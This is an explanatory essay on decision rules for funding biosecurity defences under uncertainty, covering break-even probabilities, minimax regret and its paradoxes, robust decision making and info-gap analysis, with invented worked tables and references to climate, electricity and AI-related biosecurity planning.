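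A measure can also be given too much credit for its side benefits. A government can use carbon tax revenue to reduce other taxes that discourage work or investment. Some economists counted this gain in the carbon tax's favour. Others replied, as the IPCC reports, that governments should remove those harmful taxes anyway, so the gain should not be credited to climate policy. The same reply applies to a sewage-testing programme whose supporters count the information it provides about ordinary influenza. If the health service could get that information more cheaply from clinics, the programme should be credited with no more than the cheaper method would have cost.

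A measure can also appear to be no-regret only because some of its costs were left out. The IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports both warn that studies had usually omitted some of the costs of implementing a policy or of its effects on other people. In biosecurity, these might include staff time, false alarms and delays to legitimate research. A measure whose estimated benefits barely exceed its costs may not be no-regret once these are included.

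The strict claim is also only as reliable as the list of alternatives considered, because a single better use of the money in one scenario refutes it. Hardly any expensive measure is likely to still qualify as no-regret after a serious search for such a use.

### The break-even probability

A measure that is neither strictly nor loosely no-regret may still be an easy decision if it is worth buying even when an attack is very unlikely. The break-even probability, which was 1 in 2,500 for the hypothetical $200 million programme, comes from a short formula.

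Suppose a measure costs C a year. An attack would cause a loss of L, and the measure would prevent a share r of it. If the annual probability of an attack is p, the measure's expected benefit is p × r × L a year. It is worth buying, compared with doing nothing, when

prL > C

Dividing both sides by rL gives

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The formula works whether the measure halves the damage from each attack or halves the chance of an attack, because the expected loss falls by half either way. The formula values outcomes in money and gives no extra weight to very large disasters.

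The table shows the result for a measure that costs $1 billion a year.

| Loss from an attack | Break-even probability if the measure prevents half the loss | Break-even probability if it prevents a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2% (1 in 50) |

If the loss would be $10 trillion and the measure would prevent half of it, a funder has to judge only whether the annual chance is above 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. That is much easier than estimating the chance itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent are both far above this threshold, so the funder doesn't need to choose between them. Even if the lower figure were ten times too high, the decision would be the same.

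For a loss of $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.2 per cent. The median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak was also 0.2 per cent after the laboratory trial, so the exact odds would matter again. The break-even probability also depends on whose losses the funder counts. For a country that would bear 5 per cent of a $10 trillion loss and ignores everyone else's, it is 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.02 per cent for the world as a whole.

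Many measures also help against natural outbreaks. If that benefit is worth B a year, protection against attacks has to justify only the rest of the cost, and the threshold falls to (C − B) / (rL). A measure that costs $1 billion a year and saves $900 million a year in natural outbreaks is worthwhile at a tenth of the original attack probability. If B is larger than C, the measure is worthwhile even without an attack. A small reduction in pandemic losses may be enough for this. If a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 cost the world $10 trillion, then at the 2 per cent annual probability estimated by Marani and colleagues, the expected loss would be $200 billion a year. A measure costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent only 0.5 per cent of that loss to break even.

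The weak point of break-even analysis is r, the share of the loss that the measure prevents. People argue about the probability of an attack and then assume a round number for r, although no one has seen any of these measures tested against an engineered pandemic. If the measure prevents a twentieth of the loss instead of half, the thresholds rise tenfold (right-hand column of the table), as much as they would if the attack did a tenth of the damage.

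The share of the loss that a measure prevents also depends on who attacks. Suppose a measure would prevent half the loss from an attack by an individual, but only 5 per cent of the loss from an attack by a state, which has the resources to work around it. Suppose also that the loss is $1 trillion in either case and the total chance of attack is 0.3 per cent a year. If every attack came from individuals, the expected benefit would be $1.5 billion a year, above the $1 billion cost. If half came from states, the benefit would be about $0.83 billion, and the measure would no longer be worth buying. Even a funder who knows the total probability exactly therefore needs to estimate how it divides between individuals and states.

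Averaging p and r separately can also give the wrong benefit when the same fact affects both. Suppose attackers are equally likely to be mostly clumsy or mostly skilled. If they are clumsy, the annual chance of a $1 trillion attack is 0.1 per cent and the measure prevents 90 per cent of the loss. If they are skilled, the chance is 0.5 per cent and the measure prevents 10 per cent. Separate averages give a probability of 0.3 per cent and a prevented share of 50 per cent, so the benefit again appears to be $1.5 billion a year. But the benefit is $0.9 billion if attackers are clumsy and $0.5 billion if they are skilled, so the correct average is $0.7 billion, which is less than the cost. AI could plausibly cause this pattern by making attacks both more likely and harder to stop.

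Break-even analysis also compares the measure with doing nothing. If the best alternative use of the money brings $3 of benefit per dollar, the measure must match that return, so its threshold probability triples. For the measure that prevents half the loss, the threshold becomes 0.06 per cent for a $10 trillion loss and 0.6 per cent for a $1 trillion loss. A probability of 0.3 per cent therefore no longer justifies the purchase if the loss is $1 trillion.

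The odds matter less in this comparison when the alternative is another defence against the same attack, because p and L are the same for both measures and cancel out. The funder can then choose between them by comparing how much of the loss each prevents per dollar, although this doesn't show whether either is worth buying.

### "It helps against every threat"

Advocates of broad defences often argue that governments should fund a measure because it helps against every threat. This argument depends on three premises.

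1. In every scenario, the measure reduces harm.
2. In every scenario, the reduction is worth more than the measure costs.
3. In every scenario, no other use of the same money would do more good.

The slogan includes only the first premise, and even that may not hold if attackers change their plans in response. The baseline scenario is also easy to leave off the list of threats because it involves no attack.

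The second premise is about whether the benefit is large enough to justify the cost. A measure that prevents one death in each scenario helps against every threat, but it isn't worth $1 billion. Establishing the second premise shows that a measure is loosely no-regret, and many proposals stop there. With an unlimited budget, that might be nearly enough, although Martin and Pindyck warn about judging each danger separately.

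The third premise is the strict one, and it compares the measure with other uses of the money. If it is true, the conclusion follows without any probabilities, but it is rarely true, as the laboratories and the vaccine plant showed. An advocate can fall back on the weaker claim that the measure does better than the alternatives on balance. That is far more plausible, but judging what is better on balance requires either probabilities for the scenarios or a rule for choosing without them.

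If a measure prevents the same share of the loss whoever attacks, the funder can assess it using only the total expected loss and ignore how attacks divide between individuals, states and AI systems. This advantage holds only while the funder considers the measure alone. Suppose a broad measure prevents 10 per cent of the loss from every source, and a narrow one at the same price prevents 60 per cent of the loss from individuals and nothing else. The narrow measure is better if individuals account for more than a sixth of the expected loss, so a funder choosing between the two needs to judge whether their share is that large.

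## Minimax regret, its calculation and its weaknesses

Minimax regret is a popular decision rule that needs no probabilities, so a funder can use it to choose between a broad defence and a narrow one without knowing how likely each source of attack is. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. British planners have used it for years to decide how much electricity generating capacity the country should secure.

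### Origin and formula

Minimax regret began as a correction to an earlier rule, maximin. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, developed a theory in which a statistician who lacks probabilities guards against the worst case. Applied to a payoff table, this means choosing the option whose worst possible result is the least bad, which is the maximin rule. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of Wald's work, thought this far too pessimistic and applied the same procedure to regrets instead of payoffs.

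Maximin's weakness is clearest when one scenario is a disaster in which every option does badly. Anderson and Zachary point out that maximin then selects whichever option is least bad in the disaster, even if the options barely differ there and differ a great deal in the other scenarios.

Regret leaves out the part of the loss that no option could have avoided. If option x leads to a total loss of T(x, s) in scenario s, its regret there is

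R(x, s) = T(x, s) − min T(z, s)

where the last term is the smallest loss that any available option z would give in the same scenario. The rule picks the option whose largest R(x, s), over all the scenarios, is smallest.

Regret in this sense is a quantity, usually of money, whether or not anyone feels it. Economists in the 1980s used the word for a feeling, in theories of people who give up some expected money to avoid learning later that another choice would have been better. Anderson and Zachary suggest that minimax regret may match how people ordinarily think for this reason, though that hardly shows it is a good way to decide how to spend public money.

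### Three programmes compared

Suppose a government can choose no biosecurity programme, a modest one or a large one. The invented figures below are total losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the programme.

| | Quiet future | Moderate future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 20 | 500 |
| Modest programme | 2 | 10 | 497 |
| Large programme | 10 | 15 | 495 |

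The smallest losses in the three columns are 0, 10 and 495. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

| | Quiet future | Moderate future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Modest programme | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Large programme | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks the modest programme, which is never more than $2 billion worse than the best choice. Maximin picks the large programme, because its worst loss is $495 billion, against $497 billion and $500 billion for the others. The large programme would cost the government $8 billion more than the modest one whatever happened, in exchange for being $2 billion better off in a disaster that would still cost it nearly $500 billion.

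Expected value gives a third answer, that the government should buy nothing, if the quiet, moderate and severe futures have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The expected losses are then $6.8 billion with no programme, $7.67 billion with the modest one and $15.3 billion with the large one.

Bayesians recommend working backwards from each choice to find the probabilities that would give it the highest expected value. If the severe future has a 1 per cent chance, the modest programme is best when the moderate future is more than about 16 per cent likely, which someone could reasonably believe. The large programme is best only if the severe future is more than 71 per cent likely.

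The expected-value rule can also be applied to regrets. Weighting each regret by its probability gives expected regrets of 0.95, 1.82 and 9.45. The gaps between these are the same as the gaps between the expected losses, because expected regret and expected loss always differ by the same amount for every option. Both rules can therefore use the second table, but expected value takes the weighted average of each row, while minimax regret uses only the row's largest entry.

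Working with regrets lets a planner leave the total toll of a severe pandemic uncertain, which is useful in biosecurity because estimates of that toll vary enormously. If the severe future cost an extra $5 trillion whichever programme the government chose, every regret would stay the same. The planner still has to know how much of the toll each programme would prevent, which is also the weak point of break-even analysis.

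Anderson and Zachary tested the two worst-case rules on random tables with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Minimising expected cost, knowing that the scenarios were equally likely, would give 0.325, so minimax regret did almost as well without using the probabilities. But this was an easy test for minimax regret, because ignoring likelihood does less damage when the scenarios are equally likely. Nobody thinks a bad influenza season and an engineered pandemic are equally likely.

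### An option that nobody would choose

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme with losses of 60, 60 and 470. Its loss is the lowest in the severe future, so the baseline for every regret there falls from 495 to 470.

| | Quiet future | Moderate future | Severe future | Largest regret |
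|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Modest programme | 2 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Large programme | 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Crash programme | 60 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret rejects the crash programme, which has by far the largest regret. But including it among the options changes the choice from the modest programme to the large one, even though the losses from those two stay the same. This violates a condition that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin both satisfy the condition, although maximin would choose the crash programme, because its worst-case loss of 470 is the smallest on the list.

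People who want a particular result could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable dummy option will make it the minimax-regret choice. Each of the three original programmes meets this condition. A contractor who hopes to sell the large programme could submit the crash programme without expecting it to win. An opponent of all spending could propose a venture that gains $20 billion in the quiet future and loses $600 billion in each of the others. The largest regrets of the original three would then be $20 billion, $22 billion and $30 billion, so the government would buy nothing.

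Comparing options in pairs causes a related problem. Here are some more invented losses.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Vaccines | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Masks | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If laboratories and vaccines are the only options, the largest regret is 3 for laboratories and 2 for vaccines, so minimax regret selects vaccines. The same calculation selects masks over vaccines, and laboratories over masks. A committee that compares two options and then compares the winner with the third will therefore always choose the option it considers last.

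The result can also depend on whether officials consider projects separately. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two identical projects each cost 3 in one scenario and avoid a loss of 4 in the other. An official who considers one project alone will approve it, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. An official who considers both together will approve only one, because the largest regret is 8 with neither, 6 with both and 4 with one. Two ministries that each assess one project would therefore buy more protection than a single ministry that assesses both, even with the same information and the same rule.

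Defenders reply that the crash programme is relevant because it shows that the government could have kept the severe loss down to $470 billion, so the other programmes fall further short of the best possible result than they had seemed to. Economists have also found sets of axioms that lead to minimax regret, just as Savage's later axioms lead to expected value. One set, by Jörg Stoye, keeps a weaker form of independence. If some existing option does at least as well as a new one in every scenario (not necessarily the same option each time), adding the new option can't change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. This condition doesn't apply to the crash programme because no option on the original list does as well in the severe future.

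This reply is reasonable if the new option is feasible. It is much less persuasive if the government could never afford a $60 billion programme, because then the option should not be in the table. Officials who use the rule therefore need to decide what counts as feasible before anyone with a stake in the result submits an option.

Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median result in each scenario instead of the best. In the example, this method picks the modest programme whether or not the crash programme is an option. Someone could still shift the median by adding enough dummy options, and the resulting figure no longer measures how far a choice falls short of the best. They also prove that no complete repair is possible while the rule uses ordinary regrets. With at least three options, any rule that ranks them by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets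 and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios.

Chernoff also objected that equal gaps in the table might not matter equally, since $2 billion could mean more to a country that has just lost $495 billion than to one that has lost nothing. A planner can deal with this by measuring welfare instead of money. His objection that a tiny advantage in one scenario can outweigh large ones elsewhere is harder to answer. Under minimax regret, a planner would choose an option with regrets of 10, 9 and 9 over one with regrets of 10.1, 0 and 0.

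Savage himself turned against all worst-case rules. By 1972 he was a leading Bayesian, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency.

### Choosing the scenarios

The analyst has to choose which scenarios to include. *Least worst regret* (another name for minimax regret) *analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) shows how much the result depends on that choice. Suppose a planner is choosing a single quantity, such as a level of spending, and each scenario's cost curve is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. Two scenarios then determine the answer, and the others could change or disappear without affecting it, as long as none becomes more extreme than those two.

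Zachary's main example is the generating capacity that Britain would need in the winter of 2019–20. National Grid, which ran the electricity system, considered five main scenarios and 14 variants. It put the cost of capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year and the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. The minimax-regret recommendation was 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined that figure, and the five main scenarios had no influence on it.

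In this case the choice of rule hardly mattered, mainly because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced and their cost curves had similar shapes. If National Grid had treated all 19 scenarios as equally likely and minimised expected cost, it would have arrived at 48.0 gigawatts. Even so, a government-appointed panel worried in 2021 that extreme cases were setting the requirement.

Estimates of biological attack are much further apart than estimates of electricity demand. Zachary also analyses investments in which each extra pound removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, and his result carries over to biosecurity if spending works in that way. Suppose the scenarios differ only in the annual chance of an attack, which lies somewhere between p₁ and p₂, and that even the lower figure justifies some spending. A funder who follows minimax regret will then spend exactly as much as one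 who is certain that the chance is

(p₂ − p₁) / ln(p₂ / p₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the laboratory trial ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, and for that range the formula gives 0.19 per cent. This lies between the geometric mean of the two ends (0.07 per cent) and the arithmetic mean (0.5 per cent). A funder who adopted the rule to avoid naming a probability would therefore be acting on one all the same.

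The upper end of the range affects the implied probability more than the lower end does. Raising the upper end fivefold, to 5 per cent, increases the implied probability to 0.72 per cent, while cutting the lower end fiftyfold, to one in a million, reduces it only to 0.11 per cent. The simple average of the two expert groups' estimates had a similar bias, since the sceptics' estimate hardly affected it.

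More scenarios can matter when the planner sets several quantities at once, but Anderson and Zachary show that, under similar conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice of n quantities. A government that set three budgets, for screening, surveillance and stockpiles, would be relying on at most four scenarios, however many its analysts had prepared. This limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions. In an example with three projects and five scenarios, the rule recommends doing none, but deleting any one scenario changes that recommendation, and each deletion leads to a different set of projects.

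Both papers conclude that planners who use the rule must choose extreme scenarios instead of probabilities. That seems right, and choosing scenarios can be cruder than assigning probabilities, because a far-fetched scenario gets either no weight, if the analyst leaves it out, or as much weight as any other. Anderson and Zachary propose a compromise in which the planner sets out a few core scenarios with more extreme versions of each, and states only that every extreme version is less likely than its core. This brings back some explicit judgement of likelihood without requiring exact figures.

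### Aversion to ambiguity

Critics also say that minimax regret is too averse to ambiguity, meaning that people who follow it spend too much to protect themselves against not knowing the odds. The rule is, in a precise sense, as averse to ambiguity as possible. Anderson and Zachary show that it gives the same answer as calculating each option's expected regret under every possible set of probabilities, including one in which the severe future is certain, and judging the option by the highest figure.

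Suppose the large programme worked much better than in the original table, so that the total loss in the severe future was $400 billion instead of $495 billion. The largest regrets would be $100 billion with no programme, $97 billion with the modest one and $10 billion with the large one. The large programme would be the minimax-regret choice whether the chance of the severe future was one in three or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the government would be spending $10 billion on protection with an expected value of about $100.

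*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. The original three-programme table fits that description, but in the revised table both rules select the large programme.

Most funders know enough to rule out some sets of probabilities. Suppose experts agree only that the moderate future has at most a 10 per cent chance and the severe one at most 5 per cent. In the original table, "no programme" then has the lowest expected loss under every set of probabilities within those limits, so a government that chose the modest programme would be ignoring what the experts agreed on.

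This objection is more serious in some scenarios than in others. Records of four centuries of epidemics put reasonable limits on the frequency of natural pandemics, and ignoring them would be wasteful. No comparable records exist for misaligned AI, so a funder who declines to use a probability there loses less information.

### Manski's defence

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has applied minimax regret to policing, bank regulation, vaccination and clinical treatment. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020), he defends the criterion as a response to "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions.

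Manski's main example is the report that a team at Imperial College London published in March 2020. It compared suppressing the virus with merely slowing its spread, and recommended suppression. According to media reports at the time, it helped change policy in Britain and the United States. Manski objects that the team considered the effects on the healthcare system but did not try to measure the social and economic costs. The team also assumed household compliance rates for each measure without justifying them.

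The data were also poor. Most people had not been tested and the tests missed some cases, so Manski and Francesca Molinari could credibly conclude only that the share of people infected by 24 April 2020 was between 1.7 and 61.8 per cent in New York and between 0.6 and 47.1 per cent in Italy. A government that based its policy on one figure from such a range could easily choose a policy that would be ideal if the figure were right but was bad for the actual epidemic. A government using minimax regret would instead choose the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy, across the whole range, is smallest.

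Manski accepts the use of expected value when a planner has credible probabilities. When the planner lacks them, some Bayesians recommend a default set, but Manski objects that they disagree about which default to use and that the choice affects the decision. He also doesn't claim that minimax regret is the only rational rule. The planner should first discard any option if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Among the remaining options, he says, there is no optimal way to choose, only various reasonable ways with different properties. He quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting", a description that also fits strictly no-regret measures.

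This modest position is a good answer to critics who think violating one axiom is enough to reject minimax regret, but it does less to solve the problem of choosing scenarios. Manski's planner begins by listing every state of the world he believes could occur. That is manageable for an infection rate, which must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, a range that data can narrow further. It is much harder for an outbreak caused by a misaligned AI, because people disagree about what such a system could do as well as how likely it is to do it.

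The COVID-19 paper also does not calculate a minimax-regret policy. Manski says the method should be applicable, but would need an agreed measure of social welfare and a proper account of the uncertainties. In the meantime he recommends what he calls adaptive diversification. Different places try different policies, which limits the damage from any one mistake, and governments shift towards whatever works as evidence arrives. This is less attractive for infectious disease than for, say, school reform, because an outbreak in a state with a poor policy can spread to its neighbours. It would also be little use against an attack that ended before anyone had compared the results.

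### A full-scale application to climate policy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) carried out a minimax-regret calculation in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the harm from warming. For each structure, they found the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were correct. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models, which produced a payoff table with 10,000 cells.

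The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths take longer, and 30 per cent take until after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels across the 100 models and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

The rule favours rapid cuts because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. When a path emitted about 500 billion tonnes more than was ideal, the average regret was about four times as high as when it emitted 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high.

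Rennels and colleagues contrast this path with one that maximises average welfare, treating the 100 models as equally likely. That path reaches full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to regret aversion. But the path they found with the smallest average regret also reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, which casts doubt on this explanation. Minimising average regret over equally weighted models is equivalent to maximising average welfare, for the same reason that expected regret and expected loss gave the same ranking in the three-programme example. The results could differ only because Rennels and colleagues let the welfare-maximising path take any feasible course but chose the two regret-based paths from the list of 100. So regret aversion alone can't explain the gap, and the restricted list may account for much of it.

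The study also illustrates Zachary's warning about extreme scenarios. The highest regrets come mostly from the one model of harm, out of five, in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists still disagree about whether it does. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that this model drives the result, and they suggest that better evidence about harm and future emissions would affect it most. The study also fixes each path at the start, so governments can't adjust it as they learn which model is closest to the truth.

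A biosecurity table could have the same lopsided pattern. Overspending can waste no more than the budget, while underspending might add trillions of dollars to the cost of a pandemic. Minimax regret would then favour a large programme, but only if that programme prevented a substantial part of the loss. In the original three-programme table, even the large programme prevented only $15 billion of the $500 billion in damage from the severe future, and minimax regret favoured the modest programme.

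## Robust decision making and info-gap analysis

Rennels and colleagues compared 100 fixed plans and used a rule to choose one. In robust decision making, analysts also test plans in many simulated futures, but they use the results to find where a plan fails and repair it. In info-gap analysis, they start from one best estimate and rank options by how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. With both methods, planners look for a plan that does well enough in many circumstances, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

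### Starting from the plan

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it would miss its goals. Lempert (2020) describes this as running the analysis "backwards", because analysts often make a forecast first and then look for the plan that suits it.

The first step is to frame the decision, which Lempert and colleagues break into four parts in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. For a surveillance programme, the "policy levers" might be the number of sewage-testing sites and the size of the local health teams. The "exogenous uncertainties" are things the planner can't control, such as how fast a disease spreads. The "measures" are the standards for judging the result, perhaps deaths and cost. The "relationships" connect the other three, usually in a computer model.

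Analysts then use the model to test each plan in hundreds to millions of futures, each a different combination of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, compare the alternatives' trade-offs, revise the plans and run the model again. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes repeating this cycle until the decision makers settle on a plan.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for the interested parties. They rejected several plans before finding one that did well in a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. The plan sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts policy every year to reach them, within limits on cost. The experts then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the team tested the plan against those too. The plan still failed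 in some futures, which the team described as the wager a government would make by adopting it.

In robust decision making, a robust plan is one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives. Analysts can therefore measure its regret in each future, but they consider the whole pattern of regrets instead of only the largest, so a single far-fetched future can't determine the choice the way it can under minimax regret.

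### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Scenario discovery is the step in which a computer searches simulation results for simple conditions that separate success from failure. In an invented example, a surveillance plan succeeds if it keeps an outbreak below 10,000 deaths. Analysts simulate 10,000 futures, varying how fast the disease spreads, how well the tests work and how long the public takes to respond to a warning. The plan fails in 2,820 of them.

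The search finds that most failures occur when the public takes more than three weeks to respond. This condition holds in 3,000 futures, and the plan fails in 2,400 of them. Its density, the share of those futures in which the plan fails, is 80 per cent. Its coverage, the share of all failures that it captures, is about 85 per cent. If analysts add a second condition, that the disease spreads fast, only 1,500 futures qualify, and the plan fails in 1,425 of them. The narrower condition is a more reliable sign of failure, with a density of 95 per cent, but its coverage is only about half.

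In this example, better tests would do little good, because the plan usually fails after the warning has gone out. The planners therefore move some money from testing to local health teams that can act on a warning.

| | Slow public response (3,000 futures) | Faster public response (7,000 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Fails in 2,400 (80%) | Fails in 420 (6%) |
| Revised plan | Fails in 900 (30%) | Fails in 560 (8%) |

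The revised plan does slightly worse when the public responds quickly, because it detects some outbreaks later. If q is the probability of a slow response, the revised plan is less likely to fail when

0.30q + 0.08(1 − q) < 0.80q + 0.06(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 4 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether the chance of a slow response is 20 or 60 per cent can still agree on the revised plan, since both figures are well above that threshold.

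The original plan fails in 28 per cent of the simulated futures, but its actual chance of failing may be different, because the analysts chose how many futures would have a slow response and the real proportion may not match. The 4 per cent threshold only partly avoids this problem, because it still assumes that the futures within each column are equally likely.

Planners have used the method on more ordinary problems. Lempert gives the example of Sacramento's regional transport plan, which had to improve mobility while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

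### Signposts and the response to them

Lempert and colleagues expect robust plans to often be adaptive, changing as information arrives. In an adaptive plan, the government sets out what it will do now, which signposts it will watch, and what reading will trigger a change. In biosecurity, as one signpost, the government could regularly repeat the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and tighten controls if the gap between the two groups reached a stated size.

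Signposts are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) describes how Britain responded to rising COVID-19 cases in the autumn of 2020, when it had an enormous testing programme to track them. On 21 September, SAGE, the committee that gives the British government scientific advice in emergencies, offered ministers a shortlist of five measures. They adopted one, advice to work from home, along with some weaker measures of their own. Cases kept rising until the government turned to a national lockdown at the end of October. The official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021, although a more infectious variant also contributed.

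The planning had allowed for rising cases but not for a slow government response. That summer, advisers and ministers had agreed on a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which unspecified measures would stop the growth in infections in mid-September. Birch objects that politicians shouldn't be able to build optimistic assumptions about their own actions into a worst case. Analysts using robust decision making would have treated the speed of the government's response as uncertain and simulated slow responses as well as fast ones.

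### Expert workshops on AI and biosecurity

RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held a workshop on biosecurity and AI in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. According to NTI, the workshop brought together policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity specialists and experts from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate AI systems. The roughly 25 participants answered questionnaires beforehand and then held three sessions on risk thresholds and safeguards, research priorities, and sharing resources.

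The report by Attal-Juncqua and colleagues has "uncertain artificial intelligence futures" in its title, but its summary describes no test of a plan against a set of futures. Participants preferred measurable warning signs to broad hypothetical scenarios, although strategic scenario planning was among the eight actions they proposed. They also supported access controls, auditing, safe environments for testing AI tools, and rules that can change with the technology. Expert agreement on these measures does not show that they would work across many futures.

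The workshop therefore resembled the first and last steps of robust decision making, framing the problem and choosing signposts, without the simulations in between. Simulations can find a combination of circumstances that defeats a plan and that no participant had thought of. But they can only combine factors that someone has put into the model, so experts still have to suggest those factors.

In August 2026, RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine safeguards, ranging from controls on access to AI tools to rapid outbreak response. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that the team chose them by assessing what different types of attacker could do at each step before an attack, and where each safeguard would hinder them. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre responsible, said the strategy was "designed to be robust across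 a range of future possibilities". According to the announcement, however, several safeguards become less effective if the United States acts alone. The announcement gives no failure rates or thresholds, so "robust" here reflects the experts' judgement rather than a calculation like the one for the surveillance plan.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Watching officials work through a single scenario can't show whether a plan is robust, but it might help analysts choose realistic response times for a model. A model also needs an agreed definition of success. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a May 2026 workshop at which 15 specialists began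 to identify measures of success for a set of proposed safeguards.

### Info-gap analysis and a bioterror attack

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis for planners who have a best estimate but don't know how far to trust it. The planner first states a required result, such as a maximum number of deaths. The analyst then considers errors of increasing size around the estimate. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2015) gives two conditions for the possibilities considered at each size of error. When the allowed error is zero, the best estimate must be the only possibility, and each increase in the allowed error must keep all the earlier possibilities and add new ones.

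An option's robustness is the largest error at which it is still certain to meet the requirement. For a policy q and a maximum acceptable number of deaths N_c, the robustness function is

ĥ(q, N_c) = max { h : N(q, S) ≤ N_c for every S in U(h) }

N(q, S) is the number of deaths under policy q if the true course of events is S, and U(h) contains every course of events within a fractional error h of the estimate. A robustness of 0.1 means that the policy meets the requirement as long as the estimate is off by no more than 10 per cent.

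Yoffe and Ben-Haim (2006), in *An Info-Gap Approach to Policy Selection for Bio-terror Response*, applied info-gap analysis to the choice of interventions after a bioterror attack. In their model, the infection rate is uncertain, and an intervention must keep the number of people who fall ill within a set limit. They prove that the ranking of two interventions can reverse as that limit changes.

Ben-Haim (2023), in *Epidemiology with Uncertainty*, works through a simplified version that counts deaths. The uncertain quantity is the number of people still susceptible to the disease at each moment, which falls as the infection spreads. If I₀ people are infected at the start, g more catch the disease later and a share D of them all die, the estimated number of deaths is

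N = (I₀ + g) × D

An error of h in the estimate can add up to h × g × D deaths. The largest error the policy can tolerate is therefore

ĥ = (N_c − N) / (gD)

or zero if the estimate is already above the limit.

Ben-Haim compares an innovative policy with a familiar one. Under the innovative policy, 1,000 people are infected at the start and 1,000 later. Under the familiar one, 1,300 are infected at the start and 800 later. Three in ten of those infected die under either policy, so the estimates are 600 deaths for the innovative policy and 630 for the familiar one. The table applies his formula to several limits.

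| Maximum acceptable deaths | Robustness of the innovative policy | Robustness of the familiar policy |
|---|---|---|
| 630 | 10% | 0% |
| 660 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 750 | 50% | 50% |
| 810 | 70% | 75% |

The innovative policy tolerates larger errors below 750 deaths, while the familiar policy tolerates larger errors above that number. This is because an error about how the disease spreads affects only future infections, and there are fewer of those under the familiar policy.

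Ben-Haim presents the reversal as a way to decide between a promising new method and a well-understood old one. But these figures don't represent how well anyone understands either policy. A 50 per cent error counts equally against both, even though an estimate for an untried policy is presumably more likely to be that far out. A planner who allowed for this difference would prefer the familiar policy at a limit of 750 deaths, where the two are equally robust, and perhaps at somewhat lower limits too.

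Yoffe and Ben-Haim also emphasise that a policy has no robustness for achieving exactly its estimated result. If the limit is 600 deaths, the innovative policy fails if its estimated death toll is even slightly too low. Ben-Gad and colleagues use a similar point to argue against maximising expected utility when estimates are unreliable. As a general argument, this goes too far, because the option with the best estimate can also be the most robust. In Ben-Haim's example, the innovative policy has the best estimate and is the most robust at every limit between 600 and 750 deaths.

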